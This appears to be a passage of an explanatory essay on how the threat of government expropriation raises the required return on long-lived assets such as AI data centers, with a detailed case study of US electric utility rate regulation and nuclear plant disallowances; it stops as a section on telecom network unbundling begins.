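# Expropriation risk and the economics of compute investment under political pressure

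## How the threat of a taking raises the price of capital

Expropriation occurs when a state takes an asset, its income or control over it without full compensation. The state may seize the asset outright, or let the owner keep it but change the rules until little of the income remains. Builders of mines, pipelines, power stations and telephone networks face this risk more than most businesses because they spend the money years before they earn it back and cannot move the asset if the terms worsen. Investors who anticipate the risk demand a higher return, build less or do not invest at all.

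AI has added a large new class of such assets: compute, meaning the chips, buildings and power that companies use to train and run AI models. It sits in data centers that can cost billions of dollars each. Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), forecasts that US hyperscalers' AI spending will reach about 2% of GDP in 2026, more than double the figure at the height of the telecoms boom. In 2025 and 2026 the US government and some US states also began pressuring AI labs, chip companies and data centers. The reasoning needed to judge whether that pressure makes compute more expensive comes mostly from economists in the 1970s, who used examples such as printing presses, flood plains and copper mines.

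### What counts as a taking in law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". A rule that leaves the owner in possession may also count as a taking, called a regulatory taking, if it removes enough of the property's value. The leading case is *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the terminal's owner. Under *Penn Central*, judges weigh the rule's economic impact on the owner, how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than a general program that spreads burdens widely.

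No fixed percentage of lost value triggers payment, and owners lose most of these cases. The test also gives little protection to anyone who invests in a field where the government already has wide powers, since such an owner could hardly have expected the rules to stay the same. An investor can therefore lose a great deal to the state without a taking in the legal sense, and investors price in the economic loss whether or not it is compensated.

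### Sunk cost and hold-up

A taking is worthwhile because of sunk cost, the money that the owner cannot recover by selling the asset or moving it to another use. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) works through the problem with the example of a printing press. An owner installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the price of the machine, spread over its life, comes to $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even.

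Once the press is installed, the owner has poor alternatives. Another local publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The first publisher can now claim financial trouble and cut the payment to just above $3,500. The owner would get $2,000 a day less than agreed but would still do better to accept than to switch. Without the second publisher, the payment could fall to about $2,500 before the owner preferred to remove the press. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses the other's sunk investment to force worse terms on it.

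A state that taxes a site, licenses it or controls its power supply can take from the owner as the publisher does. Unlike the publisher, it can also forbid the owner to sell the machine abroad or move it. The owner then loses the $1,000 the machine would bring elsewhere and will keep printing for anything above $1,500. Klein and colleagues noted in passing that the lesson for private investment in politically unstable countries was "painfully obvious".

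A written contract gives limited protection, because nobody can list every contingency in advance and even an owner who would win in court may give way if the delay costs more than the concession. Klein and colleagues expected the parties to protect themselves through long contracts, the threat of withdrawing future business, or common ownership of both sides of the deal. Without these protections, investors would choose less specialized equipment, which is safer but works less well. Klein and colleagues also pointed out that the owner of the equipment can hold up the customer. A press owner, for example, can demand better terms from a newspaper that has a deadline and no other press. A government that comes to depend on a single supplier of some technology is in the same position as the newspaper.

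### Why an honest government breaks its promise

The publisher in the example is an opportunist, but a government can end up acting the same way without being one. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed this for a government that wants only the public good, knows exactly what its policies do and never changes its aims. Such a government will still abandon its own best plan if it is free to choose again later.

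The steps are these:

1. The state promises good terms, because it wants the asset built.
2. The investor builds.
3. The state's best choice changes. The asset now exists, so taxing it hard no longer discourages anyone from building it, and the money has good uses elsewhere.
4. The investor, who could work all this out beforehand, builds less at step 2 or asks for more at step 1.

Taxes on savings are the clearest example of how the threat of a taking discourages investment. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote when the two men won the economics prize, describes a government that must raise a fixed sum from taxes on capital and labor. If it could commit to tax rates in advance, it would tax both moderately, because a high tax on capital discourages saving. But people save in one year and the government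 sets the tax in the next. By then the tax can't reduce the capital already saved, while a tax on labor still discourages work, so the government does best to take all the income from capital before taxing wages. Savers foresee a tax of 100% and save nothing. The whole burden then falls on labor, and everybody is worse off than if the government had committed to moderate taxes, including the people it meant to help.

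Kydland and Prescott put the point in a line of calculus. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two successive periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of investors in those periods, and S the public good that the government maximizes. Investors look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁; write this dependence as the function X₁, and the similar one for x₂ as X₂. The best plan, seen from the start, sets π₂ so that

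(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives sets the sum of the first two terms to zero and ignores the rest. The ignored part is the effect of expected second-period policy on first-period building, multiplied by what that building is worth. Investors have already built by then, so a government that looks only forward has no reason to count this effect. The two plans coincide only if investors do not respond to expected policy or their response does not matter.

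This trap is easy to see with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but hardly anyone proposes cancelling patents for that reason, because inventors would stop inventing. Kydland and Prescott's other everyday example involves too much investment rather than too little. People build houses on a flood plain because they know the government will pay for dams once the houses are there. The government can't change this by announcing that it won't pay if everyone can see that it will.

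### The obsolescing bargain

Companies do build in countries where the state is free to change its mind, although the tax example, taken literally, implies that nobody would. The economist Raymond Vernon described a milder version of the problem in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, drawing on the history of foreign companies in developing countries. He used the term "obsolescing bargain" for the shift of bargaining power from investor to host government once the investment is built. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) traces how this happens. Before it invests, a company can choose among countries, so the government has to court it. Afterwards, the company cannot move its mine or refinery out of the government's reach. As local firms learn the trade, the host needs the foreign company less, and large profits flowing abroad make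 the original terms look like a bad deal. The government's demands then grow, from higher taxes up to complete seizure.

The nationalizations of the early 1970s fit the pattern, though not uniformly. When Chile took over its copper industry in 1971, Kennecott, an American company, got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, also American, had no such allies in Chile and got nothing.

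Outside mining and oil, the pattern is much weaker. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturers in 49 developing countries and found no inherent tendency for the bargain to decay. Power could shift to the host country where the technology was mature, but where the technology kept changing, the bargain decayed very slowly and the company's position could even improve. By 2004, according to Eden and colleagues, most scholars of international business thought Vernon's model had outlived its usefulness. That may be too strong, because Kobrin measured bargaining success by the foreign parent's ownership share in the subsidiary, which does not change when a government raises a tax or the price of electricity.

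A data center resembles both industries. Its chips go out of date within a few years, so the owner, like Kobrin's high-technology manufacturers, must keep bringing in new ones that the host cannot make. The building, the land and the power connection last for decades and stay in place, like a mine. If Kobrin and Vernon are both right about their own cases, political pressure should fall mainly on these long-lived assets.

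### Why some governments hold back

A government that seizes an asset gives up future investment. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall 1990, revised version published 1994) models this tradeoff. An investor and a host country deal with each other repeatedly, and no court can bind the host, so an agreement lasts only if the host prefers to keep it. If there were a known last round, the host would seize everything in it, so the investor would not invest in that round. The host would then have no future investment to lose by seizing in the round before, and the same reasoning would rule out investment in every earlier round. Without a known last round, the host can gain more from continued investment than from a seizure.

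In simplified form, let output this year be f(I), where I is the investment. Under the agreement the host gets a payment d this year and a stream of later payments worth V today. If it grabs the whole output, the investor never returns. The host keeps its word as long as

d + V ≥ f(I).

More investment raises the right-hand side, so a worried investor starts small. If the agreement postpones the host's payments, V grows as those payments come nearer. The host then has more to lose, and the investor can safely put in more. Investment therefore starts below the efficient level and rises. The abstract of the final version, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994), gives the same result and adds that investment eventually reaches the efficient level for certain values of the model's parameters. The investor takes its profit early, and its expected returns decline over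 time.

A rise in the government's share can be a taking or part of the original agreement. The companies Vernon studied experienced it as their bargain getting worse. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the rise is agreed from the start and gives the host government a reason not to expropriate. A tax holiday that expires on schedule is an example of such an agreement. An observer who sees only that taxes went up therefore cannot tell whether the government has broken the agreement or kept it.

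The restraint depends on V, which several things can reduce. An official who will leave office in three years may care little about payments due in ten. A threat also stops deterring once it has been carried out. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka over the seizure of American oil companies' distribution facilities, and the Sri Lankan government, with no aid left to lose, went on to nationalize nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing. Finally, the model assumes that seizure ends investment. If the opportunity is so attractive that new investors keep arriving regardless of what happened to earlier ones, the host loses little by seizing and no longer has its main reason for restraint.

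Governments can also limit their own freedom to act. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes laws that take effect only after a delay, and delegation to an independent body such as a central bank. A bilateral investment treaty, in which two countries limit what each may do to the other's investors, has the same purpose. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, accept that such a treaty can solve the hold-up problem, but find that a few poor countries signing can lead all the others to sign, and that all of them may end up worse off than if none had. For a domestic investor in the United States, the nearest equivalents are the courts and the constitution, which judges in electricity cases long ago turned into something like a legal minimum return.

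### What a 3% hazard does to the rent

Suppose a lender puts up money for one year, and there is a probability h that the state takes a share L of what the borrower owes. The lender loses h × L of it on average. To come out even, the lender must charge an extra yearly interest, or spread, of roughly

spread ≈ h × L.

If the yearly probability of a taking (the hazard rate, h) is 3% and a taking would wipe out half the investment's value, the spread is about 1.5 percentage points. If it would wipe out all the value, the spread is about 3 points.

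For an asset that earns its money back over many years, the useful quantity is the yearly rent that it must bring in, after running costs. Take an asset that costs K, lasts T years and must return r a year, and suppose a taking would be total. The chance that the owner still holds it after t years is e^(−ht). Each dollar of rent due at time t is therefore worth e^(−rt) × e^(−ht), or e^(−(r+h)t), today. Adding up the rent over the asset's life and setting the total equal to the cost gives

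yearly rent = K(r + h) / (1 − e^(−(r+h)T)).

The required return rises by the hazard rate. The table applies this to three ways of spending $10 billion, with r at 8% and h at either zero or 3%. The numbers are illustrative.

| $10 billion spent on | Yearly rent, no threat | Yearly rent, 3% hazard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips lasting 5 years | $2.43 billion | $2.60 billion | 7% |
| Buildings and power lines lasting 25 years | $0.93 billion | $1.18 billion | 27% |
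| A site that is 60% chips, 40% buildings and power | $1.83 billion | $2.03 billion | 11% |

The same 3% threat raises the required rent on buildings by nearly four times as much, in percentage terms, as on chips. Chips must repay their whole cost within five years, so most of their rent goes to recovering that cost, and the threat adds little to it. Rent on a building is mostly return on money that stays invested for decades. At 3% a year, the chance of a taking is 14% within five years and 53% within twenty-five. The increase for the mixed site is near the low end because chips, at 60% of its cost, account for about 80% of its rent.

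For chips, 7% is probably too high, because an owner who can pull them out and sell them loses less than everything, so L is below one. If the owner loses half the value, the increases fall to about 4% for chips and 13% for buildings. If the state could guarantee with certainty that it would take nothing for the first five years, with the 3% hazard starting only afterwards, the rent on the buildings would rise by about 13% instead of 27%. For an investor in buildings, that guarantee is worth roughly as much as halving the loss, which fits Thomas and Worrall's finding that investors want their profits early.

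A risk of 3% a year is high for outright seizure. Thomas and Worrall cite a count by Kobrin of at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms that governments in 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. The firms made up 4.4% by book value of the foreign-owned stock in those countries, or about a quarter of a percent a year. Thomas and Worrall also cite an estimate that nearly 20% of all assets were taken without compensation between 1956 and 1972, mostly in Cuba. That is about 1.3% a year. Both annual rates are crude because the stock of foreign investment was changing throughout. Major expropriations almost stopped after 1978.

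Rich countries also reduce investors' returns by changing the rules. Between 1978 and 1982 the United Kingdom raised its basic tax on North Sea oil in several steps from 45% to 75%. On that tax alone, the owner's share of each taxable pound fell from 55 pence to 25, a loss of more than half, even though the government seized no platforms. An investor who counts such changes as well as seizures could reasonably arrive at 3%.

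### Lower income or a higher discount rate

Although the formula adds h to r, the threat often does not raise the cost of capital (the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require), at least in the sense that finance textbooks use.

An asset that promises $100 in a year, but has a 3% chance of being taken entirely by the state, will pay $97 on average. An investor who requires an 8% return will pay $89.81 for it. That price implies a return of 11.3% if the promised $100 is paid, but the expected return is still 8%. The threat lowers the expected payment without changing the required return. An investor who holds many assets in many places is barely affected by a taking that hits one of them at random, and so needs no compensation beyond the average loss.

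The required return itself rises only if takings tend to come when other investments are also doing badly, for instance when a slump has emptied the treasury or one election changes the prospects of every company at once. Investors can't protect themselves then by spreading their money over many assets. If they raised their required return from 8% to 9% for that reason, the asset in the example would be worth $88.99, a further loss on top of the 3%.

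The threat of a taking can also lower the price of capital. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the host is most tempted to expropriate when output is high, and governments do like to tax windfalls. A state that takes from owners mainly in good years reduces their average income but also makes it less sensitive to the market. Investors could therefore require a slightly lower return on the asset, even as its value drops.

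Many claims that politics "raises the cost of capital" confuse the expected loss from a taking with the extra return investors demand when such losses tend to come at bad times. An analyst who lowers the forecast for political risk and then adds three points to the discount rate for the same threat has counted it twice. A bond's spread includes both the expected loss and any extra return, so anyone who reads a hazard rate off the spread will usually overstate the probability of a taking. The difference also determines who pays. If the threat is specific to one company that has quarrelled with the government, the cost stays with that company and its customers. If the threat moves with the whole market, companies with no disputes also pay more for capital.

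### Sudden rules and data centers

In *AI's Political Impact* (August 2026), World Bank staff apply this theory to AI. They argue that companies seek higher returns, shorten their commitments or stay away when they cannot anticipate how a state will use its power. They single out data centers and chip factories because they need large investments in fixed locations. Once the capital is sunk, a government can raise the tax rate it offered, reopen the terms for land or power, require companies to keep data in the country or, in extreme cases, take the asset. The chapter cites Vernon for this mechanism. Among the levers governments can use, it also lists buying company shares and supply-chain risk designations, a US procurement measure that bars a supplier's products from defense systems and from contractors' defense work.

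World Bank staff say that companies fear sudden rule changes rather than regulation itself, since they routinely invest in heavily regulated industries. This fear makes financial sense because a tax known in advance reduces income from the first day, and an investor who finds it too high does not build. A sudden change comes after the money is spent, when the investor can no longer respond, so investors must price that risk into every project beforehand, including the many that the state will leave alone. Strict but stable rules can therefore cost an investor less than lenient ones that may not last. The chapter does not estimate the size of the effect on data centers, and the works it cites for the obsolescing bargain date from 1971 and 1984.

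India has offered foreign cloud providers and data center operators a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan has offered tax exemptions and cheap electricity. By Thomas and Worrall's reasoning, a tax holiday suits the investor, who gets paid early. But a two-decade holiday lasts longer than four generations of chips and covers most of a building's life. Its value to an investor today depends on what a government in the 2030s will gain by keeping it.

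## US electric utilities: disallowed nuclear plants and the legal floor on returns

US electric utilities have faced this kind of threat for more than a century. Private shareholders own the companies that supply about three quarters of American customers, state officials set the prices, and the companies cannot move their power stations to a friendlier state. In the 1980s, those officials refused to let utilities charge customers for billions of dollars already spent on nuclear plants. The dispute led to a Supreme Court ruling on what the state owes such investors and produced data on how other utilities reacted.

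### How a commission sets the price

A state usually gives a utility a monopoly in its area. In return a public utility commission, a state agency whose members the governor appoints or the voters elect, decides what the company may charge. The commission works out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base).

The rate base is the capital on which the company may earn a return. It includes power stations, lines, substations, trucks and offices, normally valued at their original cost minus depreciation. Depreciation charges repay the capital over the asset's life, and the allowed return pays lenders and shareholders for its use until then. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) gives the example of a utility with a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8%, which may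 collect $800 million a year for interest and profit. Debt supplies about half of a typical utility's capital, and the commission can determine its cost from the company's bonds. Shareholders supply the other half. Nobody can observe what return they require, so the utility, consumer advocates and the commission argue about it in a hearing called a rate case. The new prices hold until the next case, on average about three years later.

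Under this arrangement, a commission can easily take from the owner by lowering the allowed return or removing a plant from the rate base. A nuclear plant is especially exposed because most of its cost is construction, so once it is built, its owner will keep running it for any price that covers fuel and wages. The owner of the printing press in the hold-up example could remove the machine, but a utility has a legal duty to go on serving its customers. Those customers also vote, and they gain from lower prices.

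### The plants that customers did not pay for

In the late 1960s, utilities expected demand for electricity to keep growing fast and ordered nuclear plants to meet it. Growth slowed after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Inflation and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took a decade to build, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators required changes to reactors already partly built. According to government figures, 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their initial estimates to build, excluding interest.

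Shareholders were already doing badly by then. A commission sets prices based on the costs of a single "test year", so when costs rise quickly the company falls short of its allowed return until the next rate case. Peter Navarro, then a researcher at Harvard, warned in 1981 that this kind of regulation would lead to power shortages. According to him, commissions allowed an average return of 13.3% in 1978, but few utilities earned their allowed return.

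As the reactors neared completion, commissions faced sudden and very unpopular price rises. Many held prudence reviews, in which investigators used construction records to judge what a competent manager would have spent, given what was known at the time. The commission then disallowed anything the company had spent beyond that. Some commissions also excluded capacity that customers turned out not to need. State regulators disallowed about $19 billion of spending on power plants between 1981 and 1991, most of it on nuclear plants. Pacific Gas & Electric's Diablo Canyon plant in California cost $5.5 billion, and a staff attorney at the state commission expected the company to recover only about $3.5 billion of that (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The law barred Public Service Company of New Hampshire from charging its customers for the Seabrook reactor until it ran, and the company went bankrupt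 in 1988 while waiting.

None of this proves that the states behaved badly. A utility that recovers every dollar it spends has little reason to spend carefully, and a prudence review is the customers' main protection against waste. But a commission that wanted to exploit the companies' sunk costs would also hold a review and find imprudence. Telling an honest review from an exploitative one requires looking at what the law allowed and how other utilities behaved.

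### What the Constitution guarantees

In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court set the minimum return that a regulated company can demand. Hope, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, sold West Virginia gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The federal commission set Hope's rate base at $33.7 million, starting from the property's original cost, and allowed a return of 6.5%. That gave Hope about $2.2 million a year, down from at least $5.8 million. Hope argued for a return of 8% on a rate base of $66 million, based on the cost of rebuilding its property at current prices.

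The Court sided with the commission. "It is not theory but the impact of the rate order which counts," wrote Justice Douglas. A commission may use any method, as long as the resulting rates bring in enough revenue to cover the company's running costs, interest and a dividend. The return to shareholders should match what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk and be high enough to keep the company's credit sound and attract new capital. The rate order for Hope easily met this standard. Over four decades, the company had paid more than $97 million in dividends on roughly $17 million that its owner had put in.

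Douglas also explained why a judge can't measure how much value the order destroyed, as would be natural in most takings cases. The market value of a regulated company depends on the prices that investors expect the regulator to allow, so a court that protected this value would stop the regulator from lowering prices it had set too high. The order cut Hope's income by more than 60%, but it was not a taking because the remaining income was still a normal return on the money invested. This floor exists only for companies whose prices the state sets. The owner of a data center, who sells computing at market prices, has only the much vaguer *Penn Central* test.

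*Hope* left open what happens to money that a utility spends sensibly on a plant that never runs. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). In 1967 Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined three other utilities in a plan to build seven large nuclear units, and in 1980 the group cancelled four of them. Duquesne had spent $34.7 million on the four and Pennsylvania Power $9.6 million. The state commission investigated and found that the decisions had been reasonable at every stage. The utilities' lawyer told the Court at oral argument that the commission itself had believed in 1973 that the extra capacity was needed.

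The commission therefore let Duquesne collect the money from customers over ten years, but with no return on the unpaid balance. This was still a partial loss, because at the 11.64% overall return Duquesne was then earning, ten yearly payments of $3.5 million are worth about $20 million, less than 60% of what the company had spent. About a month before the rate case closed, the state legislature passed Act 335, which prohibited utilities from charging for a plant until it was "used and useful in service to the public". Pennsylvania's highest court read the law as barring any charge for the cancelled plants.

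The justices found no taking, mainly because the loss was small. The four plants came to about 1.9% of Duquesne's rate base, and leaving them out cut its yearly revenue by 0.4%. Duquesne could still earn 16.14% on its shareholders' capital. The commission could lawfully have allowed the ten payments and set a slightly lower return on equity, leaving the company with the same revenue. Nobody had argued that the company would struggle to raise money.

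The utilities' industry association wanted the Court to make "prudent investment" the constitutional rule, so that a utility would recover what it had reasonably spent whether or not the plant proved useful. The older rule, "fair value", gives the owner a return on what the plant is worth today, which may be more than it cost or nothing. The Court refused to impose either rule, but it warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched between them to suit itself.

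An example shows why the warning matters. A plant costs $100 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth $140 or $60. Under prudent investment, the owner earns a return on $100 in either case. Under fair value, the owner earns a return on $140 or $60, which is also $100 on average. If the regulator applies prudent investment to plants worth $140 and fair value to those worth $60, the owner earns a return on $100 or $60, an average of $80. An investor who needs 8% on the $100 cost would then need an allowed return of 10%.

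Pennsylvania had done something close to this by imposing a fair-value test on failed plants in a system that otherwise paid only historical cost. The justices treated the change as too small to matter. They also presumed that the commission would raise the allowed return to reflect the extra risk, a factual question that nobody had tested in the case. Justice Scalia, joined by two others, added that judges may have to count every prudent dollar when they decide whether the total return is confiscatory. On that view, a larger exclusion might well have been unconstitutional. The California staff attorney thought a victory for the utilities could have let Pacific Gas & Electric demand all $5.5 billion for Diablo Canyon. Pennsylvania's legislature had allowed recovery for cancelled plants again in October 1985, too late to help Duquesne.

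### Whether the fear spread

Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, used the disallowances of the 1980s to test whether commissions were punishing badly run companies or exploiting sunk costs. Exploitation should worry every utility a commission regulates, because each one's next plant will also be a sunk cost, whereas punishment for bad management should not worry well-run companies. They therefore examined how readily all the utilities under a given commission went on investing, including those that had not lost money.

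The comparison needs both the utilities that had costs disallowed and their neighbors that did not. A company that has just lost a billion dollars will probably invest less because it has less cash and weaker credit, so its cutback is weak evidence of the regulator's motives. A cutback by its unaffected neighbors would be much stronger evidence. Lyon and Mayo found little evidence of opportunism. On their reading, the disallowances look more like penalties for bad management than like the obsolescing bargain at work.

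This is the most direct evidence on the electricity cases, and it weakens any claim that one harsh decision deters a whole industry from investing. But utilities must by law keep building enough to serve their customers, so fear of disallowances might change which projects they choose (small gas plants, or power bought from others) more than how much they invest. A comparison of companies within one state also can't detect a fear that spread to all of them at once. US utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades after 1978, but slower demand and rising costs had ended the orders before most of the disallowances.

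The untouched companies may have stayed calm because the legal floor made the regulators' promise believable. *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions* (Gilbert and Newbery 1994) models a utility and a regulator who deal with each other repeatedly while demand varies randomly. The regulator is always tempted to pay too little for existing plants and, as in Thomas and Worrall's model, is held back only by the prospect of losing future investment.

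In simplified form, let R be the yearly payment for capital that the regulator promised, F the least that a court would let it pay, and V the value to customers of the utility's continued investment. The regulator keeps its promise as long as

V ≥ R − F.

With no courts, F is zero and the regulator gains the whole of R by cheating. A legal floor reduces this gain, so a smaller V is enough to deter cheating. Gilbert and Newbery found that, under their model's assumptions, a constitutional commitment to an adequate return on prudently invested capital can sustain efficient investment in a wider range of circumstances than either the same regulation without the commitment or regulation that fixes the price. The utility industry asked for this commitment in *Duquesne*, but the Court left in place only a weaker one, a floor under the company's total return with no promise about any single plant.

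Cities regulated electric companies through franchise contracts before state commissions took over. The commissions were supposed to be more trustworthy, so if fear of expropriation had been holding companies back, investment should have risen after the change. Instead, US electrical censuses from 1902 to 1937 show that utilities' propensity to invest fell substantially. This fits better with the idea that the companies had captured the commissions and used them to avoid competition.

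### Market risk and the cushion

So far the regulator has appeared as a source of risk. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that it also removes some. His regulator wants political support M, which falls when the price p rises and grows with the industry's profit π. Since a higher price brings more profit (up to the monopoly level), the regulator picks the price at which the support lost from customers equals the support gained from owners:

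−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) · (∂π/∂p).

When costs jump, this regulator divides the increase between customers and owners, because customers would revolt if they had to pay all of it. When costs fall or demand booms, it gives customers part of the gain. Profits therefore swing less than they would without regulation, so shareholders should accept a lower return.

The usual measure of such risk is beta, which is how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market. A share with a beta of 0.3 tends to move 0.3% when the market moves 1%. Investors can't diversify this risk away, so they want a higher return for bearing it. An "asset beta" removes the effect of the company's borrowing, so that firms with different debts can be compared.

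How much risk the owners bear depends on the type of regulation. Under American rate-of-return regulation, the commission resets prices so that the company can earn its allowed return, and customers bear much of any cost shock. Under a price cap, which Britain adopted when it privatized its utilities, the regulator fixes the path of prices for several years. The company keeps whatever it saves, but it also bears losses from things it can't control, such as fuel prices and recessions. *Regulatory Structure and Risk and Infrastructure Firms* (Alexander, Mayer and Weeds, 1996) compared the betas of regulated companies across Europe, the Americas and the Pacific. Investors bore the most market risk under price caps and the least under rate-of-return regulation.

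The differences are large. Figures for 1990 to 1994 from Oxford Economic Research Associates, the consultancy where Mayer worked, look like this:

| Industry | US, rate of return | UK, price cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Water | 0.29 | 0.67 |

If investors require an extra 5 percentage points a year to hold the whole market, the gap adds 3.2 points to the cost of capital in the gas industry and 1.9 points in water. A fixed promise about the price can therefore make capital more expensive than it would be if officials kept interfering to hold the company's return steady.

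Some of the gap may have other causes. Alexander and colleagues point out that the American system rests on long-settled case law, while Britain's was new and open to political change. The companies also faced different amounts of competition. In the United States, AT&T had a beta of 0.72 under a price cap, and the other telephone companies averaged 0.52 under rate-of-return regulation, but AT&T had to compete for its long-distance customers and most of the others did not.

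Beta also doesn't measure the risk that the nuclear owners faced, because the disallowance of one company's reactor has little to do with the stock market. Financial economists argued after *Duquesne* that if a commission allows exactly the market's required return but occasionally disallows the cost of a prudent plant, the utility's investors earn too little on average. To compensate them fairly, the commission would have to add an insurance premium, like the h × L that a lender charges.

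### Returns that rose like rockets and fell like feathers

Shareholders seem to have received a large premium. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected more than 3,500 significant rate cases of US electric and gas utilities from 1980 to 2022 and compared the return on equity each commission allowed with estimates of the return shareholders required. Interest rates fell sharply over those four decades, but allowed returns fell much less.

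The estimates of the required return use the standard formula in finance, the risk-free interest rate plus beta times the market's return above that rate. Under the central assumptions, commissions allowed returns 2 to 5 percentage points higher than shareholders required over roughly the last three decades. Under assumptions at the high end of what the industry has used, the excess was 0.5 to 2 points. Britain's regulators allowed returns up to 4 points lower than America's in the same period and still attracted enough investment. This is striking because British utilities had higher betas in the early 1990s, meaning their owners carried more market risk.

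Part of the reason is that utilities can usually choose when to file a rate case, and they file sooner when their costs of capital have risen than when they have fallen. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that about half of a one-point change in the ten-year government bond yield eventually passes through to allowed returns in either direction. Increases pass through faster than decreases, a pattern that economists who study gasoline prices call "rockets and feathers". Each additional year a case lasted was associated with a gap about 0.14 points wider. Commissions allowed about 0.3 points less in fully litigated cases than in settled ones.

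They also found some evidence that commissions are more generous to utilities when wholesale energy is cheap and customers' bills are low. This is roughly how Peltzman's regulator would behave, dividing the gains from lower costs between customers and utilities.

A utility that earns more than its cost of capital has a reason to own as much capital as possible, which economists call the Averch–Johnson effect (1962). An earlier version of *Rate of return regulation revisited* (2026) found that one extra percentage point of return on equity went with 3–4% more capital, mostly in local distribution networks, and with no clear increase in running costs. The revised version puts the increase in capital at 2–4%. Customers overpaid by about $7 billion a year on the central estimate (range $3–11 billion), mostly because of the high return itself rather than the extra capital.

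Utilities dispute the estimates used to judge their returns. The standard formula is known to underestimate the cost of equity for shares with low betas, and an article in the trade journal Public Utilities Fortnightly raises a second problem. Analysts estimate the cost of equity from companies whose shares trade well above book value, so debt is a small part of their capital at market value. Commissions then apply the estimate to capital at book value, where debt is a larger part and equity is therefore riskier. Correcting for this can turn an estimate of 9% into an allowed return of 11%.

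The arithmetic is right, but it relies on a market value far above the rate base, and that gap needs explaining. A regulated company that earned just its cost of capital on its rate base should be worth roughly its rate base. A much higher market value suggests that investors expect it to earn more, and a correction that starts from the market price builds that excess into the next decision. Justice Douglas had recognized the same circularity in 1944.

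A harder objection to Dunkle Werner and Jarvis comes from one of their own benchmarks. If the required return on equity moves only half as much as government bond yields, a rule Vermont's commission has used, the excess shrinks to between zero and one percentage point. The size of the overpayment therefore depends largely on how much shareholders lower the return they require when interest rates fall, which nobody can observe directly. The British comparison and the high share prices both favor the larger estimate.

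### Who owed whom

The timing is wrong for the premium to be compensation for the risk of another Diablo Canyon. Disallowances were heaviest in the 1980s and then faded, whereas the gap between allowed returns and market rates grew over the following decades. Utilities' credit ratings hardly moved in 35 years, so lenders did not think the business was becoming riskier.

Utilities' excess returns have also been much larger than their losses from disallowances. Equity is a little under half of a utility's capital, so an excess return of two percentage points on equity brings in about 1% of the rate base every year. Two years of that would have covered the loss that Duquesne took to the Supreme Court. Across the industry, the $19 billion disallowed in the 1980s is roughly $45 billion in 2019 prices, while thirty years of excess returns total more than $90 billion at the lowest estimate and over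 $200 billion at the central one.

Owners in the 1970s and 1980s may still have been underpaid. Under Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's high-end assumptions, commissions in those decades allowed returns well below the cost of equity, even before any disallowance. They consider this implausible because the companies kept investing heavily. But a utility with a legal duty to serve has to invest even when returns are poor, so continued investment is weak evidence that returns were adequate. Navarro's complaint about the inflation years also suggests that owners were underpaid.

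The people who gained are also mostly not the people who lost. An investor who bought utility shares in 2015 paid a price that already reflected the generous returns, and so could expect only an ordinary profit. If a commission now cut the allowed return to the true cost of capital, customers would stop overpaying and the shares would drop. To this investor the cut would look just like a taking, though under *Hope* no court would order compensation.

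## Telecoms: forced network sharing and the return on new lines

A state can cut the value of an investment by ordering its owner to rent it to competitors at a price the state sets, without taking ownership of it, taxing it or regulating retail prices. The owner still pays for repairs and bears the risk of low demand, while rivals use the asset to compete for customers. The United States and the European Union both ordered their former telephone monopolies to share their lines in this way within a few years of 1996, and economists still disagree about how the orders affected investment.

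### Unbundling and TELRIC

In 1982 AT&T settled a government antitrust suit by giving up its local telephone companies, but each of them kept a monopoly in its own area. Congress tried to end these monopolies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act required the incumbents to connect their networks to new entrants' networks, sell entrants their retail services at a wholesale price, and lease them individual parts of the network, such as the switch that routes calls or the "loop", the wire that runs to a customer's home. Regulators call this leasing of separate parts unbundling. If the companies could not agree on a rent, a state commission set it using a method that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) prescribed.

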